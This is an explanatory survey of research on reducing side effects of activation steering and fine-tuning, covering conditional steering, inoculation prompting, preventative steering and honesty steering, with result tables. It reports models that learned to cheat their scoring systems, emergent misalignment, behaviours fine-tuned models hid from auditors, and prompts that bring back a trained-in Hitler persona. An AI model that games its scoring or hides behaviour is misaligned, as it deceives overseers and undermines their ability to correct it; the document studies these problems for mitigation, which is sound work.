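The easiest way to reduce a side effect is to weaken the intervention, but this also weakens the intended change. A useful remedy must reduce the side effect while preserving more of the intended change than weakening would. Researchers have tried limiting when steering is applied, preparing a model to be steered, changing what fine-tuning teaches it, and using one method to repair the damage from another.

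### Steering only where it is needed

Conditional steering acts only on inputs that meet some test, so it can leave alone those where the model would have behaved well anyway. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, apply such a test to every token. Their method, DSAS, reduces toxic language in three steps:

1. Run 32 toxic and 32 ordinary sentences through the model, and average each sentence's activations at every layer where steering will act.
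2. At each of these layers, train a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of sentence apart. Its output g is near 1 for toxic text and near 0 for ordinary text.
3. While the model writes, set

new h = (1 − g) × h + g × (steered h)

With an ordinary steering vector, this is the same as adding gαv, so a token that looks half toxic gets half the usual push.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared DSAS with three other conditional methods. CAST decides for each input whether to steer. MERA scales the steering strength by the activation's distance from a classifier's boundary. AlphaSteer learns a matrix that should leave ordinary activations unchanged. For each method, the researchers chose the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%. The table shows the remaining toxicity in per cent.

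| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Difference of means | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Difference of means with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |

At these settings, DSAS made steering more effective but no less damaging. Steering lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU accuracy from 74.2% to 73.0% with or without DSAS, but toxicity was lower with DSAS. CAST didn't reduce that model's accuracy, and toxicity was almost the same as with DSAS. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues combined DSAS with two other kinds of steering, toxicity on Qwen2.5-7B was higher than with CAST. Their conclusion that DSAS gives a better trade-off than all three rivals is therefore less well supported for Qwen2.5-7B, the largest model, than for the two smaller ones.

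DSAS reduces side effects on inputs that don't need steering, but not on those that do. One demonstration used bananas as a stand-in for toxic content and took the steering vector from sentences refusing to discuss them. Ordinary steering turned the opening of a fairy tale into text about programming, while with DSAS it remained a fairy tale. But when the prompt was about a monkey that loved bananas, the model with DSAS wrote about cheese or apples, or produced nonsense about computer files, instead of refusing.

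### What misses and false alarms cost

A detector can miss inputs that need steering or raise false alarms on inputs that don't. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 requests would lead to toxic answers. When steering acts, it fixes 80% of the toxic answers and spoils 10% of the ordinary ones. Then

answers fixed = 1,000 × (1 − miss rate) × 0.8

answers spoiled = 9,000 × false-alarm rate × 0.1

| Detector | Answers fixed | Answers spoiled |
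|---|---|---|
| None, steer everything | 800 | 900 |
| 10% misses, 5% false alarms | 720 | 45 |
| 10% misses, 50% false alarms | 720 | 450 |
| 50% misses, 5% false alarms | 400 | 45 |

The detector's misses make steering less effective, and its false alarms bring back side effects. Even a mediocre detector helps in this example, but the calculation assumes that errors are random. Misses are likely to be more common on disguised harmful requests, whose activations can resemble those of harmless ones. If the detector misses 70% of requests with a particular disguise, steering fixes only 24% of them, however well the detector does on average.

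False alarms can also do more damage than steering everything, if the conditional method pushes harder. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports such a case with an honesty vector on Llama-3.3-70B. It describes two methods, which both measure how far each token's activation lies along the honesty direction and leave the token alone if it is above a boundary. Below the boundary, they differ:

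- Steer-to-Target-Projection moves every token to the same point, far on the honest side.
- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection moves each token in proportion to its distance from the boundary.

If the boundary is at 0 and the target is at 10, the first method moves a clearly dishonest token at −2 by 12 and a neutral token at −0.1 by 10.1. If the second method moves each token by eight times its distance below the boundary, it moves the same two tokens by 16 and 0.8, respectively.

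On Llama, much neutral text fell near or below the boundary. MMLU accuracy dropped from 82.2% to 65.8% with the target method and to 78.9% with the mirror method. Adding a fixed vector everywhere lowered accuracy by about 13 points, less than the target method did. The mirror method had a smaller side effect but was also less effective. When a system prompt told the model to hide its mistakes, its honesty score was 24 out of 100 without steering, 62 with the mirror method and 77 with the target method. On Qwen3.6-27B, the target method lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 0.6 points under honesty steering, so the problem depends on where a model's neutral text lies.

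### Preparing a model to be steered

A developer can reduce side effects by training the model instead of limiting the steering vector. In *Steering Without Side Effects* (2024), Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues trained a model to give nearly the same next-token probabilities on harmless requests with steering as without it, then steered the trained model. Because the training covers only harmless requests, the vector can still change the model's responses to others. Compared with the original Llama-2-chat-7B, their best method prevented 44% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and left helpfulness on harmless requests almost unchanged.

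A newer method changes only the part of the model that receives the vector. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, replace the feed-forward part of one layer with a transcoder, a wider network in which only a few units are active at a time. The method, Supervised Transcoder Replacement, has three steps:

1. Train the transcoder together with a temporary steering vector. With steering on, the training strengthens the target behaviour and keeps the original model's responses to harmful requests. With steering off, it keeps the original responses to everything.
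2. Freeze the transcoder and discard the temporary vector.
3. Build a new vector by any of the usual methods, using 256 of the transcoder's units.

They targeted corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or modification. Each cell below gives the average probability of the corrigible answer to a two-way question, then the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled. The harmful requests come from three datasets that Yu and colleagues did not use in training. The vectors are differences of means.

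| | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unsteered | 77.1%, 11.4% | 76.7%, 17.2% | 73.2%, 10.9% |
| Original, steered | 80.3%, 45.9% | 83.2%, 25.8% | 81.5%, 32.8% |
| With transcoder, unsteered | 78.5%, 10.9% | 79.3%, 16.3% | 78.2%, 11.1% |
| With transcoder, steered | 79.5%, 14.5% | 82.2%, 14.4% | 84.1%, 12.3% |

In the original Gemma-3-4B, steering towards corrigibility raised the rate of harmful answers from 11.4% to 45.9%. With the transcoder, the steered model gave harmful answers 14.5% of the time and was almost as corrigible.

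The models with the transcoder were already more corrigible before steering, so some of their corrigibility after steering came from the transcoder rather than the vector. On Gemma-3-4B, steering raised corrigibility by 3.2 points in the original model but only 1.0 point with the transcoder, so the transcoder may have improved safety partly by weakening the steering. This is less of a concern on Gemma-3-12B, where the vector kept about 70% of its effect on corrigibility while the increase in harmful answers fell from 21.9 points to 1.2.

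On Llama, adding the transcoder to OPIUM, a method that already optimises its vector to preserve refusals, did not clearly improve safety. Harmful answers fell from 17.4% to 16.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. OPIUM alone had left little to repair, since the unsteered rate was 17.2%. On the two Gemma models, OPIUM alone had not prevented the damage to safety, and the transcoder greatly reduced it.

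A developer has to specify what to protect before training the transcoder. Yu and colleagues protected responses to harmful requests and tested the same kind of behaviour, so their results don't show whether the method would prevent an unanticipated side effect, such as a political shift.

### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

Fine-tuning data often contain a wanted and an unwanted trait in the same answers. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, deal with this by adding a system prompt to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, then dropping the prompt when people use the model. It relies on the fact that a model has little to learn from answers it would already give. Roughly,

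change in a trait = k × (its level in the training answers − the level the model already shows with the training prompt)

where k is how far the change carries over to conversations without the prompt. Suppose that every training answer is in Spanish, and that the model would answer in Spanish 0% of the time by itself and 95% of the time when asked. The gap to learn is then 100 points without the request and 5 points with it.

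The same reasoning predicts that a prompt can be too strong. If 60% of the training answers are brief but the prompt makes the model brief 90% of the time, the difference is −30 percentage points, and training makes the model less brief than before. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, saw this happen in a toy experiment. In a different experiment, they trained a model on playful, brief answers while asking for brevity. The model learned almost as much playfulness as it would have without the request, but almost none of the brevity.

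Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. However, it used capitals, the wanted trait, less consistently than after ordinary fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B did not show this loss.

The method also worked against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues used three datasets: insecure code, answers that exploit flaws in how a task is scored, and unusual tastes in art and music. A single prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced misaligned answers to unrelated questions for all three. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. A similarly worded prompt that didn't mention the code's errors had no such benefit, which suggests that the prompt has to describe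 the trait.

Evidence for inoculation extends beyond small experiments to production reinforcement learning. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 report by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in that setting. The misalignment arose when a model learned to cheat its scoring system.

Inoculation fails when a prompt can't bring out the trait. Riché and colleagues tried it on a cipher the model didn't know, hate speech that a safety-trained model refused to write, and sycophancy in a base model that followed instructions poorly. It was among the weakest methods in all three cases.

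### When the trait returns

Inoculation teaches a model not to show a trait by default, but the trait can return when a prompt resembles the training prompt. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on five datasets of harmful advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. Without a system prompt, 1.2% of answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 48.1% when they restored the training prompt.

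That prompt openly asks for malice, so a high rate is not surprising, and harmless prompts are a better test. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write secure code" could bring back misalignment in models trained on insecure code with inoculation prompting. Dubiński and colleagues got the same result on GPT-4.1 with prompts telling it to be honest or truth-seeking. Those prompts didn't cause misalignment in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

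Dubiński and colleagues also inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler persona, using questions with the formatting that normally triggers it. The training prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Of the ten inoculated models they trained, four never identified as Hitler without a system prompt, three did so at most 1% of the time, and inoculation clearly failed in one. But when they put the training prompt back, the nine successful models identified as Hitler nearly 100% of the time, far more often than the model without inoculation had.

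Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes brought back the Hitler persona. With a prompt to be funny when role-playing, the persona appeared at rates from 0% to 90% across models that differed only in their random seed. A different training prompt, to answer as a well-known person from the 20th century might, suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back. Developers therefore can't assume that all successful inoculation prompts are equally safe.

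Comparing a model's activations could help developers choose which prompts to test for the trait's return. Kwon and colleagues compared the model's activations under each test prompt with its activations on the training examples. On Qwen2.5-7B, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for similarity in meaning between the prompts. On the 14-billion-parameter version, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.51. These results don't show that similar activations cause the trait to return.

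Training on the model's own answers doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Dubiński and colleagues found that it greatly reduced the return of misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B.

### Showing the model where the trait stops

Plain inoculation never shows the model how to behave when the prompt doesn't ask for the unwanted trait. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues address this in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) by including a small set of clean examples, which have the wanted trait but not the unwanted one. They pair these with varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait, and use the inoculation prompt for all other examples. In their main tests, 5% of the distinct examples were clean, but they repeated these enough to make up 25% of training.

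Across six combinations of model and traits, the models showed the unwanted trait without being asked less often than after plain inoculation, and they kept more of the wanted trait on average. Emergent misalignment was also lower on all three datasets of harmful advice. Repeating the clean examples under the inoculation prompt helped less, so the varied prompts mattered as well as the repetition.

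The method depends on picking the clean examples correctly. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues put examples with the unwanted trait among the clean ones, the trait returned much more often. Treating clean examples as contaminated had little effect, so it is safer to leave doubtful examples out of the clean set than to include them. Users could still get the trait by asking for it. The researchers reduced this by tying the trait to a password during training, but anyone with both the password and the original prompt could still get it.

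*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) instead builds the request around a trained token, which ordinary text shouldn't resemble. In Qwen, none of 1,040 typed system prompts produced the same internal state as the trained label. On data that taught cheating, the trait came back less often than with other inoculation methods. The approach failed on two other tasks. In one, the label was an instruction to be mean, so typing it made most of the models harass people. In the other, models agreed with wrong answers more often than after another form of inoculation.

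### Steering during training

A steering vector can replace the inoculation prompt. *Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced preventative steering, which adds a vector for the unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards. Because the vector supplies the trait, fitting the training data requires less change to the weights in that direction. The sycophancy experiment in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* used this method.

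Steering a model after training means applying the vector every time someone uses the model, which can make every answer worse. A fixed honesty vector, for example, lowered MMLU scores by 13 points. Preventative steering applies the vector only during training, so any remaining side effects must come from what the weights learned.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, does the opposite. It removes the directions associated with an unwanted concept from the activations during training. For one direction d of length 1,

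new h = h − (h·d)d

Removing a direction prevents training from using it, whereas preventative steering makes it unnecessary to learn. Removal can also stop the model from learning what it was meant to learn, as it did in Nadaf's experiment with bad advice.

Riché and colleagues compared these methods in nine experiments with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each dataset contained a wanted trait, such as answering in French, and an unwanted one, such as sycophancy or emergent misalignment. Both traits could spread to new questions, and the aim was to stop only the unwanted one from spreading. Among the existing methods, inoculation prompting and preventative steering gave the best trade-offs, and concept ablation did less well on average. The KL penalty, which worked well against broad misalignment, did worst because it limits the spread of both traits.

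Riché and colleagues also tested their own method, the inoculation adapter. They train one LoRA on the unwanted trait alone, freeze it, and attach it while training a second LoRA on the mixed data, then discard the first. The adapter worked in all three cases where a prompt couldn't bring out the trait, while preventative steering worked in two. With the adapter, far fewer prompts unexpectedly brought the trait back. The basic version showed no clear case of this in three experiments, and an automated search for harmful prompts found no new weaknesses.

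However, the wanted trait was weaker than with inoculation prompting or preventative steering. Two variants that adjust the adapters' strength kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less. The results also varied so much between experiments that the average advantage over the older methods remains uncertain. Random weights of the same size had almost no effect, so the benefit depends on the adapter having learned something.

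### Repairing fine-tuning with an honesty vector

Steering can partly counteract a side effect that a model has already acquired. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tested this on Llama-3.3-70B after fine-tuning on risky financial advice had made it broadly misaligned. The honesty vector used for steering came from the original model and was based on 50 scenarios in which an assistant either admitted or hid a mistake. None of the scenarios were intended as examples of emergent misalignment.

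| Model | Misaligned answers | Average alignment (0–100) | Honesty on the MASK test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 98.7 | 56.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 40.7% | 45.2 | 46.2% |
| Fine-tuned, target method | 24.2% | 60.9 | 79.4% |
| Fine-tuned, mirror method | 20.8% | 60.6 | 74.6% |

Steering removed 41% of the misaligned answers with the target method and 49% with the mirror method. Honesty rose well above its original level, so weak steering towards honesty can't explain the remaining misalignment. A more likely reason is that fine-tuning changed more than honesty. An honest assistant can still recommend a reckless investment if it sincerely favours taking risks.

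The repair also has side effects. It made the model more honest than the original, a change that is probably welcome. The target method had also lowered the original Llama's MMLU score by 16 points. The mirror method is the better choice here, because it had lowered that score by only about 3 points and it removed more misalignment.

The same vector can also help find side effects. In AuditBench, an AI investigator looks for behaviours that fine-tuned models have learned to hide. It found 83 to 91% of them when it could steer the models towards honesty by either of two methods, compared with 42 to 44% without steering.
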